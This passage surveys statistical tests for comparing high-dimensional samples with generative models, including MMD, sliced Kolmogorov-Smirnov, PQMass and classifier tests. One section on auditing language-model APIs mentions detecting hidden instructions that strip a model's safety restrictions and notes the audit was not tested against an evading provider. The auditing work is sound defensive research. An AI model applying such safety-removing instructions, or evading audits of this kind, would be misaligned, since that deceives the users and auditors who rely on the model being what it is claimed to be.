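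Researchers still use the typicality test. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies it to single images using a bound on a diffusion model's likelihood and reports significant gains. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes a correction based on typical sets in its benchmark on recordings of brain activity. But according to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), generative models are still worse at detecting out-of-distribution data than dedicated discriminative models, which learn to tell categories apart.

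Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, abandoned likelihoods and returned to a classical test. They run a flow backward on one image, which should produce 3,072 independent values from a standard normal distribution. An Anderson-Darling test checks whether the values are normally distributed, and a second statistic checks for correlations among them. The image's score is the more extreme of the two results, relative to held-out images. The table gives the AUC for single images:

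| Training data | Foreign images | Low likelihood | Typicality | Test on the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test did worse than guessing at telling CelebA faces from CIFAR-10 images. The likelihoods of the faces cluster more tightly than those of the more varied CIFAR-10 images, so the faces look more typical than the CIFAR-10 images do. The images the test ranked as least typical were CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

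Plain backgrounds also cause false alarms in the test on the noise, because the flow fails to turn them into normally distributed noise. The Anderson-Darling statistic ignores the order of the 3,072 values, and the second statistic detects only one kind of dependence. Because the test scores each image separately, it would pass a generator that returned the same realistic image every time.

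## Can projections or learned cells bring the classical tests back?

A tester can use the chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on high-dimensional data by first reducing each observation to a single number or sorting it into one of a few cells. With suitable critical values, the tests have the right error rates in any number of dimensions, but they can only detect differences that remain after this reduction.

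### One variable at a time

The simplest reduction is to test each variable separately. According to Diefenbacher and colleagues, a standard approach in physics is to plot histograms of each important quantity for the real and generated data, then compare the bins with a chi-square test. An expert can see at once which quantity is wrong. Physicists also look at pairs of quantities and check whether the generated data obey physical laws such as conservation of energy, because a model can match the real data on average and still break a law.

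Separate histograms of each variable don't show how the variables depend on each other. Suppose we make fake portraits by copying each pixel from the same position in a different, randomly chosen real portrait. The results look like noise, but each pixel has the right distribution, so the fakes pass the one-variable tests as often as real portraits do.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. A 32-by-32 color image has 3,072 values, and testing each at the 5 percent level gives about 154 false alarms on average, even if the model is perfect. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov critical value then rises from 1.36/√n to 2.42/√n, so detecting a given gap takes about three times as much data. The correction is stricter than necessary when neighboring pixels are strongly correlated. For two samples, repeatedly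 shuffling whole images between them and recording the largest of the 3,072 statistics each time gives a more accurate threshold.

Correcting for extra tests therefore requires little extra data. The larger obstacle is the number of combinations to check. The 3,072 values form 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples, and a difference may involve more than three values at once.

Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend using binned chi-square values mainly for comparisons at a fixed sample size, such as ranking several models against the same reference data. The value is hard to interpret as an absolute measure of quality because it depends on the bins and the sample sizes. With n observations in each sample and counts O₁ and O₂ in each bin, the statistic is

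χ² = Σ (O₁ − O₂)² / (O₁ + O₂)

With k bins and n observations per sample, the two-sample chi-square statistic averages about k − 1 + n Σ (p − q)²/(p + q), where p and q are the true bin probabilities of the two distributions. A model that scores 49 with 20 bins and 10,000 observations per sample would score about 319 with 100,000, although its errors are the same.

### Random projections

A projection reduces each data point to one number by taking a weighted sum of its variables. The weights form a direction θ, and their squares add up to 1. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that two distributions are equal if their projections have the same distribution in every direction. This holds because the average of e^(itθ·x) depends only on the distribution of the projection θ·x. The averages for every number t and direction θ make up the characteristic function, which determines the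 distribution of x.

Samuele Grossi, Marco Letizia and Riccardo Torre turned this into a test in *Refereeing the Referees*. Their sliced Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic averages the ordinary two-sample statistic over K random directions:

SKS = (1/K) Σ √(nm/(n + m)) · max over u of |F_θ(u) − G_θ(u)|

Here n and m are the sample sizes, and F_θ and G_θ are the empirical distribution functions of the two projected samples. Averaging changes the critical value. For one 20-variable distribution and samples of 50,000, the simulated value at the 5 percent level was 1.12, compared with 1.36 for a single projection.

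Grossi and colleagues compared this statistic with two others. One averages the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics of the separate variables. The other, the sliced Wasserstein distance, sorts the projected values in each sample and averages the differences between values of the same rank, so it measures how far points would have to move. Their artificial data were correlated normal distributions and mixtures of normal distributions in 5, 20 and 100 dimensions. They made each kind of change gradually larger until the average statistic reached the critical value. The table gives the smallest detectable change at the 5 percent level for 20 variables and 50,000 observations per sample:

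| Distribution and change | Separate variables | Sliced Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Sliced Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, shifted means | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Mixture, larger spreads | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Mixture, weaker correlations | Not detected | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Normal, shifted means | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Normal, larger spreads | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Normal, weaker correlations | Not detected | 0.038 | 0.028 |

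In the first kind of change, each mean moves by a random amount up to the value shown. In the second, each standard deviation grows by a random fraction up to that value. In the third, the fraction shown of each variable's values is shuffled, which weakens the correlations but leaves every histogram unchanged. The separate-variable test cannot detect this, but the sliced tests can when only 2 to 4 percent of the values are shuffled.

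The separate-variable test was much more sensitive to the other changes in the mixture, whose variables have several narrow peaks. A small shift of a narrow peak opens a large gap in that variable's distribution function, but a random projection blends the peak with 19 other variables. All three tests were far less sensitive than the best possible test, a likelihood-ratio test with both distributions known, which could detect shifts of 0.0002 in the mixture's means.

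Grossi and colleagues also used simulated particle jets with 3 or 90 variables. For the three-variable jets, the sliced Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's sensitivity depended heavily on the choice of units. Momentum and mass are large numbers in their original units, so they dominate most projections, and the test detected weaker correlations only when 30 percent of the values were shuffled. After rescaling every variable to unit variance, the test detected them with 6 percent shuffled. Rescaling does not affect the separate-variable test.

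All three tests run fast enough to calibrate by simulation. On the 20-variable mixture, computing 10,000 values of each test statistic under the null hypothesis took 155 seconds for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on separate variables, 338 for sliced Wasserstein and 509 for sliced Kolmogorov-Smirnov. On the three-variable jets, where the data had to be resampled, computing 1,000 values took about 2 minutes for sliced Wasserstein, 32 for separate variables and 73 for sliced Kolmogorov-Smirnov. Grossi and colleagues had trouble running the two Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests efficiently in parallel on resampled data.

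### When every projection is accurate

A tester could look for the direction with the largest gap instead of averaging over random directions. Chance gaps are then larger, because some directions will look wrong by accident. *Empirical Approximation of the Gaussian Distribution in ℝ^d* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2024) gives an extreme case. If there are fewer observations than dimensions, some direction is perpendicular to every observation, so all the projected values are exactly zero. For normal data, the true distribution function just below zero is about one half and the empirical one is 0, so the gap is at least 1/2. With 2,000 images of 3,072 values each, such a direction always exists.

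When the number of observations n exceeds the dimension d, the empirical distribution functions of all the projections are simultaneously accurate to within about √(d/n). For normal data, this bound can be improved only by a constant factor. For 50,000 images, √(d/n) is 0.25, while the typical error in a single direction, 1/√n, is 0.004.

A smaller set of directions gives smaller errors. In *A Uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality* (2025), Bartl and Mendelson replace the dimension d with a measure of the set's complexity. For directions that combine at most s variables, this measure is about s·ln(e·d/s). For pairs of the 3,072 values (s = 2), it is about 17, and the error for 50,000 images falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

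This result requires that the projections have thin tails and no sharp spikes in their densities. It can fail if each variable is −1 or +1, like a black or white pixel. For any large sample size, there is then a dimension and a set of directions of low complexity in which some projection is off by at least 0.1. The √(d/n) bound for all directions does not need these conditions.

### What random directions miss

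Chance error in the projections therefore grows only moderately with the dimension. The worse problem, as with the multivariate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, is that the signal can almost disappear.

In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction gives each variable a weight of about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Suppose the variables are independent and normal, and one of them shifts by one standard deviation. A typical projection then shifts by 0.018 standard deviations, and the largest gap between the two distribution functions is 0.007. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov critical value falls to that level at about 70,000 observations per sample. Testing the shifted variable alone needs about 25 observations per sample, or about 80 after correcting for 3,072 tests. Averaging over many directions reduces the noise, which recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

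Averaging over projections helps less when a difference involves many variables at once. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1984 that, under mild conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data look nearly normal, even when the data themselves are not. Two distributions with the same means and covariances can therefore look almost identical in most directions. In the earlier sign example with 20 variables, no direction has a gap of more than about 0.0002, so even a tester who knew the best direction would need about 50 million observations.

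The Cramér-Wold theorem guarantees only that two different distributions differ along some direction, and that difference may be small. Diefenbacher and colleagues list weak sensitivity to localized errors as the main limitation of every test that summarizes the whole distribution in one number, including the sliced tests. A tester can apply such a test to one region at a time, but has to choose the regions.

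### Transforming the data with the model

If the stated distribution is a model, the tester can use the model itself to simplify the data. Murray Rosenblatt described the standard method in 1952, the same variable-by-variable transformation that Justel, Peña and Zamar later used:

U₁ = F(x₁), U₂ = F(x₂ | x₁), …, U_d = F(x_d | x₁, …, x_(d−1))

Each U is a percentile, and if the model is right, the U's are independent and uniform. Autoregressive models already provide the conditional distributions needed to compute them. Running a flow backward gives normal values instead of uniform ones.

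The transformation makes one-variable tests more informative. In the fake portraits, for example, a pixel that doesn't match its neighbors would get an extreme percentile. But the tester must still check that the U's are jointly uniform, which is a goodness-of-fit problem in the same number of dimensions. One-variable tests can still fail, as in the sign example, where the null distribution is already uniform, so the transformation changes nothing and every U passes its own test.

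A tester can also pool all the transformed values from one observation, as Bomatter and colleagues did with flows. In *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) ran a diffusion model backward on 200 photographs and used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the resulting noise values were normal. Most p-values were below 10^(−50) when the model ran for few steps, but with more steps they rose to levels that real noise would produce by chance. Some photographs still had extremely low p-values even though the model could reconstruct them well from the noise. Blending the noise of two such photographs often produced poor images, and many of these failures disappeared when Bodin and colleagues excluded noise with a p-value below 0.001.

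Like the Anderson-Darling test on a flow's noise, this test does not depend on the order of the values. However, it can reject a vector that has the right length but whose values are all equal, which the annulus method would accept.

### Ranks for language models

A similar transformation works for text. Companies often host openly available language models and charge users for access. To save money, a company could secretly substitute a quantized model, which stores its weights with fewer bits. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting such a substitution as a two-sample problem, where one sample is responses from the company's model and the other is responses from a trusted copy of the original.

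Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 prompts once to the API and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model. They score each response by taking the logarithm of the rank the trusted copy gives each token among the possible next tokens, then averaging over the response. For each prompt, r is the fraction of the trusted copy's scores that are below the API's score, with ties broken at random. If the models are the same, r is approximately uniform for every prompt, even though scores differ greatly between prompts.

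A Cramér-von Mises test, which averages the squared gap between distribution functions instead of taking the largest, checks whether the 100 values are uniform. With the values in increasing order, the statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same scores pooled over all prompts, and with a kernel test that compares the texts character by character. The company might substitute the cheaper model for only some requests, so the table gives each test's power averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100 percent. A test that rejected at random 5 percent of the time would have an average power of 0.05.

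| Substituted model | Rank test | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The rank test did best on the 4-bit models, but no test reliably detected the 8-bit ones. Hidden instructions that removed a model's safety restrictions were much easier to detect, and the rank test's average power was at least 0.86 for all six combinations of model and instructions.

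The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was weak partly because its critical value was too high. When the same model ran on a different type of chip, the test rejected less than 1 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. This is probably because both samples used the same prompts, so the large differences between prompts widened both distributions without creating gaps between them. The rank test avoids this by making each comparison within a prompt, but its false-alarm rate was 6 to 9 percent.

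*DiFR* (2025) notes that the rank test needs the trusted copy's token probabilities, so it only works for models that the tester can run. It also misses any change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. Changes in the scores can also cancel out if ranks tend to be high for half of the prompts and low for the other half. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method against a company that knows about it and tries to evade detection.

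### Cells around data points

The chi-square test needs cells, and a regular grid in many dimensions has far too many. A tester can instead fix the number of cells and use the data to place them. In *On GANs and GMMs* (2018), Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss grouped training images into clusters and assigned each generated image to the nearest cluster. They tested each cluster separately and counted those whose shares of real and generated images differed significantly, which they called "statistically different bins." With 100 clusters and a 5 percent level, about five should differ by chance, so the count measures quality but is not a p-value.

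*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) takes a similar approach to text. It converts texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, groups these into cells, and compares how human and generated texts are distributed among the cells. The resulting score agrees with human judgments of quality. Methods that skipped the embeddings failed to show the expected trends, so the choice of representation matters as much as the choice of cells.

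Lemos, Sharief and colleagues (2024), in *PQMass*, combine all the cells into one chi-square test:

1. Choose k reference points at random, half from each sample, and remove them from the samples.
2. Assign every remaining observation to its nearest reference point. Each point's cell, known as a Voronoi cell, is the region closer to it than to any other reference point.
3. Compare the two sets of counts with Pearson's two-sample statistic, using k − 1 degrees of freedom.

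The tester can repeat the procedure with new reference points to reduce the effect of an unlucky choice. The method needs no training and works for any data with a distance measure. Lemos and colleagues report that it works on moderately high-dimensional data without first extracting features. *Tackling the Problem of Distributional Shifts* (2024) applied it to galaxy images, using 100 cells and five sets of 2,048 images from each distribution. Each cell received an average of about 20 images from each set, while a grid in the same space would leave nearly every cell empty.

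Data-based cells can still hold very uneven numbers of observations. The squared distance between an observation x and a reference point z is |x|² + |z|² − 2x·z. For standard normal data in 3,072 dimensions, |z|² typically varies by about 78 from one reference point to another, and 2x·z by about 111. Reference points slightly closer to the center are therefore nearest to many more observations. With 100 cells and 2,048 observations, roughly half of the cells would have expected counts below five. In such cases, calibrating the test by shuffling would be safer than using the chi-square table.

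Lemos and colleagues prove that even two cells can reveal a difference between distributions with smooth densities. The boundary between two cells is flat. If every flat boundary divided both distributions in the same proportions, all their projections would match and the distributions would be equal. So if the distributions differ, some pairs of reference points must give cells whose probabilities differ between the two distributions. As the number of cells grows, the chance of finding a difference approaches 1.

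With a fixed set of cells, though, PQMass misses changes within cells, as any chi-square test does. The guarantee also doesn't cover the size of the difference. In the sign example, two cells can do no better than the best projection.

A generator that memorizes its training data can also pass these tests. Suppose it outputs training images chosen at random, and a tester draws a sample the same size as the training set and compares the two using 100 cells. Their cell counts will be more alike than those of two independent samples, so the chi-square statistic will average about 50 instead of 99. A tester who rejects only large values would pass the generator with a p-value close to 1, so an unusually small statistic should also count as a warning.

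Lemos and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that both samples came from the same distribution, which is the misreading that the American Statistical Association warned against. *MIRA* (2026) adds that the p-value varies too much from sample to sample to be suitable for ranking models. It also points out that PQMass needs several samples from both distributions, so it cannot check whether a model gives the right distribution for each input, such as each prompt or measurement.

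### High-density regions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a sample with a stated distribution over a sequence of regions, each containing the one before. On a line, these are the regions to the left of x as x increases. Wolfgang Polonik proposed in 1999 using high-density regions instead. For each probability α, C(α) is the smallest region that has probability α under the stated distribution. The statistic is the largest difference between α and the fraction of the sample in C(α). These regions don't depend on the direction of the axes, and there is only one sequence of them in any number of dimensions.

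If the stated density is known, C(α) contains the points whose density is above some threshold, so the test is equivalent to a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on likelihoods and has the same weakness. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and Kalousis, 2024) repeats Polonik's example of normal data with every value replaced by its absolute value, which the statistic can't distinguish from ordinary normal data. The typicality test fails on the same example.

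The remedy is to use the high-density regions of both distributions. For the distribution of positive values, these regions run from 0 to some number c. The normal distribution gives each of them half as much probability, so the largest gap between the two probabilities is 1/2. Polonik proved that if both sets of regions are unique and the tester knows them, the largest gap is zero only when the distributions are equal. But Falkiewicz and colleagues describe finding the right regions as almost equivalent to learning the distribution. Comparing two flows avoids this difficulty because their densities are available.

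Glazer and colleagues made the idea practical in 2012 by using support vector machines to learn approximate regions, which they used to detect changes in streams of data. Falkiewicz and colleagues use a neural network, called a critic, that scores each image. Each region contains the images that score below a given threshold. The distance is the largest difference, across all regions, between the fraction of real images and the fraction of generated images that fall in the region.

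They use this distance to train a generator rather than to test one. The critic learns to separate real from generated images while the generator learns to reduce the gaps between them. During training, they replaced the largest gap with an average. On images that each combine three handwritten digits, their generator and a rival method, WGAN-GP, both produced all 1,000 combinations, while an ordinary generative adversarial network produced 808 on average. On CIFAR-10 photographs, none of the three methods came close to the real distribution.

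To use such regions in a test, the tester must train the critic on one part of the data and compare the fractions on another. Otherwise the regions could reflect differences between the samples that are due only to chance. The critic gives each image a single score, so the tester can also apply the ordinary two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the scores from the second part. That test has its usual false-positive rate however many dimensions the images have, but its power depends on whether the critic has learned to score real and generated images differently.

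## What do kernel, distance and classifier tests offer instead?

Testers can compare high-dimensional samples by the distances between observations, without using cells, distribution functions or a choice of projection. If distances between the two samples tend to be larger than distances within them, the distributions probably differ. Kernel tests use similarity instead of distance, and classifier tests train a model to tell the samples apart. Shuffling the sample labels gives these tests the right false-positive rate in any number of dimensions, but their power still depends on the dimension and on how the distributions differ.

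### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Let X and X′ be independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ independent draws from another. The squared energy distance is

D² = 2·E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where E stands for an average and the bars for straight-line distance. If the average distances are finite, D² is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The tester estimates it by averaging over pairs of observations.

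The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, replaces distance with a kernel k(x, y), which is larger for more similar observations:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2·E k(X, Y)

The usual kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−|x − y|²/(2γ²)), whose width γ sets the distance at which two observations stop counting as similar. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets its name from an equivalent definition, the largest difference between a function's averages over the two distributions, among all functions in a class that the kernel defines. The energy distance is the special case of MMD with the kernel −|x − y| (Stone, 2026, *PTED*).

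Suppose the first sample is 0 and 1, and the second is 3 and 5. The four distances between the samples are 3, 5, 2 and 4, which average 3.5. The distances within the samples are 1 and 2, so the estimate of D² is 2 × 3.5 − 1 − 2 = 4. For the Gaussian kernel, a common rule sets γ to the median of all the pairwise distances, which is 2.5 here. The kernel is then 0.923 for the first sample's pair, 0.726 for the second's and 0.4065 on average between the samples. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.923 + 0.726 − 2 × 0.4065 = 0.836.

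The tester finds the p-value by shuffling observations between the samples. Four observations form two pairs in only three ways:

| Division | D² | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 3, 5 (the real samples) | 4 | 0.84 |
| 0, 3 and 1, 5 | −2 | −0.49 |
| 0, 5 and 1, 3 | −2 | −0.35 |

The estimates can be negative because they leave out each observation's distance to itself. The real samples give the largest value of both statistics, but with three equally likely divisions the p-value can't be lower than 1/3. Ten observations per sample allow 92,378 divisions, so testers usually try N random shuffles instead of every division. If K of the shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (K + 1)/(N + 1).

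Computing all distances between n observations of d variables takes about n²·d steps. Shuffling only rearranges the distances, so Stone's software, PTED, computes them once. With 2,048 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in each sample, the test took 0.03 seconds on a graphics processor. For larger samples, PTED can measure distances only to a subset of the observations, called landmarks. With 512 landmarks out of 8,192 observations, it ran almost ten times as fast and lost almost no power.

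### String kernels for text

A kernel can also compare data that are not numbers. *Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 paper on checking which language model a company is running, uses MMD with a string kernel that counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same character. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77 percent against a range of altered models. The paper also tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave responses with a different distribution from those generated with the weights Meta had released.

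With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' character frequencies at each position. The test can therefore miss changes in the dependence between characters at different positions, just as testing pixels separately misses changes in the dependence between pixels.

### How power falls with the dimension

Kernel and distance tests can lose power in high dimensions, as Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. Some researchers had believed otherwise, partly because the error in estimating MMD² is at most about 1/√n in any dimension, for a kernel with values between 0 and 1. But accurate estimation doesn't guarantee power, because MMD² itself can shrink toward zero as the dimension grows.

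Suppose both distributions consist of d independent normal variables with variance 1, and a single mean differs by 1. For the Gaussian kernel, their formula becomes

MMD² = 2·(1 + 2/γ²)^(−d/2) · (1 − e^(−1/(4 + 2γ²)))

The median distance between observations is about √(2d). With γ set to this value, MMD² is about 0.3/d. With γ fixed at 1, MMD² falls exponentially as d grows, because even two observations from the same distribution become too far apart to count as similar.

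A smaller MMD² does not by itself mean less power, since chance variation in the estimate shrinks too. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived the power directly. Let Ψ be the length of the vector of mean shifts, in standard deviations. With n observations per sample and independent variables of equal variance, the power at the 5 percent level is approximately

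Φ[(nΨ²/√8 − 1.645·√d) / √(d + nΨ²)]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies both formulas to a shift of one standard deviation in one variable, with 100 observations per sample.

| Variables | MMD², median width | MMD², width 1 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0013 | Over 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 4 × 10^(−25) | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10^(−239) | 0.31 |
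| 3,072 | 0.0001 | 10^(−733) | 0.16 |

The power formula applies to both the energy distance and MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel. Ramdas and colleagues proved it for kernel widths well above the median distance, and their experiments suggest that it also holds at the median. These omnibus tests are as powerful as a test designed only for differences in means.

No other test can do better in the worst case, because the formula matches a lower bound that Ramdas and colleagues proved for shifts of a given size in an unknown direction. A tester who knew which mean had shifted would need only about six observations per sample for power of one half, in any number of dimensions. Without that knowledge, the tester would need about 4.65·√d/Ψ², or 260 per sample for 3,072 variables.

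The distance tests need 260, far fewer than the 70,000 that a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on one random projection needs for the same shift. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests of all 3,072 variables need only about 80, because the whole shift is in one variable. If the shift were instead spread across all the variables, moving each mean by 0.018 standard deviations, Ψ would still be 1 and the distance tests would still need 260, but each separate test would have very little to detect.

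Whether power seems to fall in an experiment also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed while adding variables. Reddi and colleagues recommend fixing the KL divergence, because it measures how easily two known distributions can be told apart. Shifting one mean by 1 gives a divergence of 1/2 in any dimension, but shifting all d means by 1 gives d/2, so each added variable makes the problem easier. Arthur Gretton and colleagues, who helped develop MMD, shifted every mean in one 2012 paper and found that dimension hardly affected power. In another paper that year they shifted only one mean, and power fell quickly with dimension.

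Faster versions of a test can have much less power. One version of MMD runs in time proportional to the sample size because it compares only a few pairs of observations. In *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) found that, for a shift of fixed size, this version's power tends to 1 if the sample size grows faster than the dimension. For the full version, the sample size only has to grow faster than the square root of the dimension. With 3,072 variables and a shift of one standard deviation, the faster version needs about 66,000 observations per sample to reach a power of one half, compared with 260 for the full version.

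### What distances reveal in practice

Stone compared how well several methods distinguish two samples of 2,048 handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image. One sample had white noise added, fewer zeros than usual, or pairs of digits blended together. PTED and Gaussian-kernel MMD detected all three changes and performed almost identically. PQMass, which sorts images into cells around reference images, failed to detect even the strongest noise, as did a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test along the direction in which the images vary most.

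PTED can also reject when the energy distance is unusually small, which is a sign that a generator has copied its training data. Stone placed a narrow bell-shaped curve on each of 256 training points and compared samples from this mixture with the training data. The two-sided PTED test detected the copying, and a two-sided MMD test would have too. But when the curves were so wide that the mixture was visibly blurred, neither PTED nor MMD rejected it.

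Every method in the comparison failed to detect a lone extreme outlier, however far away it was. PTED misses it because the outlier always lands in one sample or the other when the data are shuffled, so the shuffled statistics are about as large as the real one. One catastrophic error among 100 generated samples may therefore go undetected, although a person looking at the data would notice it immediately.

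The test is also limited when one sample is a single observation. It then ranks that observation's total distance from the others, so with 128 others the p-value can't fall below 1/129. More reference data lowers this minimum, but the power against a given alternative stays below 1 with only one new observation.

### Choosing the kernel width

Reddi and colleagues found that the median rule gave the highest power in the normal example, but it did badly when they used a Laplace kernel on Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails. In that case, the best width grew in proportion to d, while the median distance grew only in proportion to √d. At the median width, MMD² shrank exponentially.

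The kernel's width also determines which differences the test can detect. A very wide Gaussian kernel is close to a quadratic function of distance, so the test mostly compares means. A narrow kernel responds to local detail, but only if enough observations are close together.

*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) gives a two-variable example in which both distributions have nine clusters in a three-by-three grid. The clusters are round in one distribution, while most are stretched along a diagonal in the other. The median rule sets the kernel width close to the spacing of the grid, which is far too wide to reveal the shape of a cluster. With 360 observations per sample, the Gaussian-kernel test rejected 5.5 percent of the time, barely more than its false-alarm rate of 5 percent. MMDAgg, which combines tests with many kernel widths and sets their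 thresholds jointly, rejected 94 percent of the time.

### Using only the slope of the log-density

MMD and the energy distance need samples from both distributions. The kernelised Stein discrepancy instead compares data with a model's density q, and it needs only the score of q, s(x) = ∇ ln q(x). For an energy-based model, the score is −∇E(x), which doesn't involve the unknown constant Z.

The method relies on an identity that Charles Stein introduced in 1972. With one variable, if the data come from q and f is a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast, then

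s(x)·f(x) + f′(x)

averages to zero. Multiplying this expression by q gives the derivative of q·f, and the integral of that derivative is zero because q·f vanishes at both ends. For a standard normal model, s(x) = −x. Choosing f(x) = 1 gives −x, which checks that the mean is 0. Choosing f(x) = x gives 1 − x², which checks that the average square is 1. If the data have mean 0 and variance 0.8, the second average is 0.2 instead of zero.

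The kernelised version finds the function f with the largest average in a class that a kernel defines. No search is necessary, because the square of that maximum is the average over pairs of data points x and x′ of

u(x, x′) = s(x)·s(x′)·k + s(x)·∂k/∂x′ + s(x′)·∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′

The tester computes one gradient per observation and then about n² pairwise terms. To set the threshold, the tester can either simulate samples from the model and recompute the statistic, or use the wild bootstrap, which imitates chance variation by giving the terms random signs. Xu and Reinert (2022) caution in *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models* that the wild bootstrap may not control the error rate when the sample size is fixed.

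Because it relies on the slope of the log-density, the discrepancy can miss errors in the proportions of separate clusters. Suppose a model has two equal clusters at −10 and +10, each with standard deviation 1, but 90 percent of the real data are in the right-hand one. The slope near each cluster is the same whatever their proportions, so the discrepancy is almost zero. A chi-square test with two cells would nearly always detect this error with 20 observations.

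Xu and Reinert extended the method to models that can only produce samples, by estimating the scores from generated data. Estimating the score for one pixel given all the others would take too much data, so they replace the other pixels with a summary such as their mean. The test then checks only how each pixel varies given that summary, which can be the same for two different distributions.

### Classifier tests

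A classifier test uses the data to learn where two distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab revived the idea in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests for GAN Evaluation and Causal Discovery* (2016), and trace it to Jerome Friedman in 2003. The tester labels each observation with the sample it came from, shuffles the labeled data and divides them into two parts. A classifier trains on the first part and predicts the labels in the second. If the distributions are equal and the samples are the same size, each prediction has a 50 percent chance of being correct, so the number of correct predictions behaves like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 1,000 observations in the second part, accuracy above about 52.6 percent is significant at the 5 percent level.

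A classifier test has to divide limited data between training the classifier and measuring its accuracy. If both steps used the same data, a flexible classifier could memorize the labels and reach 100 percent accuracy even if both samples came from the same distribution.

A classifier's best possible accuracy is (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the total variation distance between the distributions. At a distance of 0.1, even the best possible classifier is right only 55 percent of the time, and the test needs about 270 held-out observations for power of one half. If the trained classifier is 51 percent accurate, the test needs about 6,800.

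A classifier that does no better than guessing therefore doesn't show that the samples match. It may have had too little data, an unsuitable design or a poor training run. In the earlier sign example, where half of the cube is empty, a classifier that used the product of the signs would be right 75 percent of the time. But the product of many signs is a standard example of a pattern that neural networks struggle to learn.

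Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, found such failures with simulated particle jets. They distorted a set of jets in seven ways and trained ParticleNet, a leading jet classifier at the time, to distinguish the distorted jets from the originals. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. ParticleNet's AUC was 0.97 when they blurred all the particles' measurements, but only between 0.50 and 0.54 when they changed the proportions of light and heavy jets.

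Kansal and colleagues concluded that the classifier was insensitive to errors of the second kind, but they did not calculate how much the AUC would vary by chance. With 10,000 held-out jets of each kind, it would vary by only about 0.004, so an AUC of 0.52 would be strong evidence of a difference. They also object that training is slow and hard to reproduce, and that scores from separately trained classifiers are difficult to compare.

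A classifier can also tell two samples apart by differences the tester doesn't care about. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested generative adversarial networks trained on photographs of bedrooms and faces. Their tests on raw pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however realistic the images looked, because the generators left small pixel-level artifacts. The researchers then described each image by the output of a network trained to recognize objects. With these features, the tests ranked the generators in an order the researchers judged sensible.

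### A learned likelihood ratio

The New Physics Learning Machine, or NPLM, learns the difference between two samples without splitting them. Its name comes from its original purpose, finding unexpected particles in collision data. From the data, NPLM estimates the likelihood ratio used in Neyman and Pearson's most powerful test. It assumes that the tested data have density e^(f(x))·p(x), where p is the reference density and f is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels. A classifier finds the weights. For n tested observations and m reference observations, the statistic is

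t = 2·[Σ f(x) over the tested data − (n/m)·Σ (e^(f(x)) − 1) over the reference data]
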